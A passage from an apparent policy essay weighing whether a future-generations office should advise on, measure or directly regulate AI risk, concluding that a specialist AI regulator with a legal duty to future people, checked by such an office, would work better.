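However, climate advisers have a measurable quantity to limit and years of notice before each carbon budget begins. AI risk has no agreed unit, and a government that took six months to respond to advice about a model might find that the company had already replaced it. The low acceptance rate for the climate committee's policy advice also suggests that a government could fulfil a duty to respond by politely rejecting the advice.

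Speed is an easier problem to solve than measurement. Advisers could recommend rules in advance instead of commenting on each release, and the law could require an answer within two weeks when the risk is urgent. For measurement, the future-generations office would have to rely on AISI or a similar institute. AISI could estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, and the office could advise ministers on how to treat a small chance of permanent harm. Its advice would have most effect if a regulator then had to enforce whatever limits ministers chose, since the system already has a good adviser and would otherwise only gain another.

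Regulating developers is the role in which such an office would have the largest effect, if it worked. The regulator that MPs proposed could pause dangerous training, which might prevent a catastrophe. Giving the job to a future-generations office would also make sure that the regulator considered more than this year's consumers and investors.

But the office would need engineers, lawyers, secure facilities and emergency staff, and would become mainly an AI regulator, with only a few people working on future generations. Its work on other subjects, from pensions to flood defences, would probably suffer. Giving a single official with a vague mandate to protect the unborn great power over a large industry would also make the usual doubts about these offices' legitimacy much more serious. A company barred from selling a product could argue in court that the decision should not depend on one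 commissioner's view of the year 2100, and the court might sympathise.

Supporters could reply that any effective regulator will need money and discretion, and that a regulator without a duty to future people might ignore their interests. That is a good reason to give the regulator such a duty, but a commissioner doesn't have to run it. Parliament could create a specialist AI regulator with a legal duty to guard against irreversible harm to future generations. A future-generations office could then check whether the regulator was taking that duty seriously, and report publicly if it wasn't.
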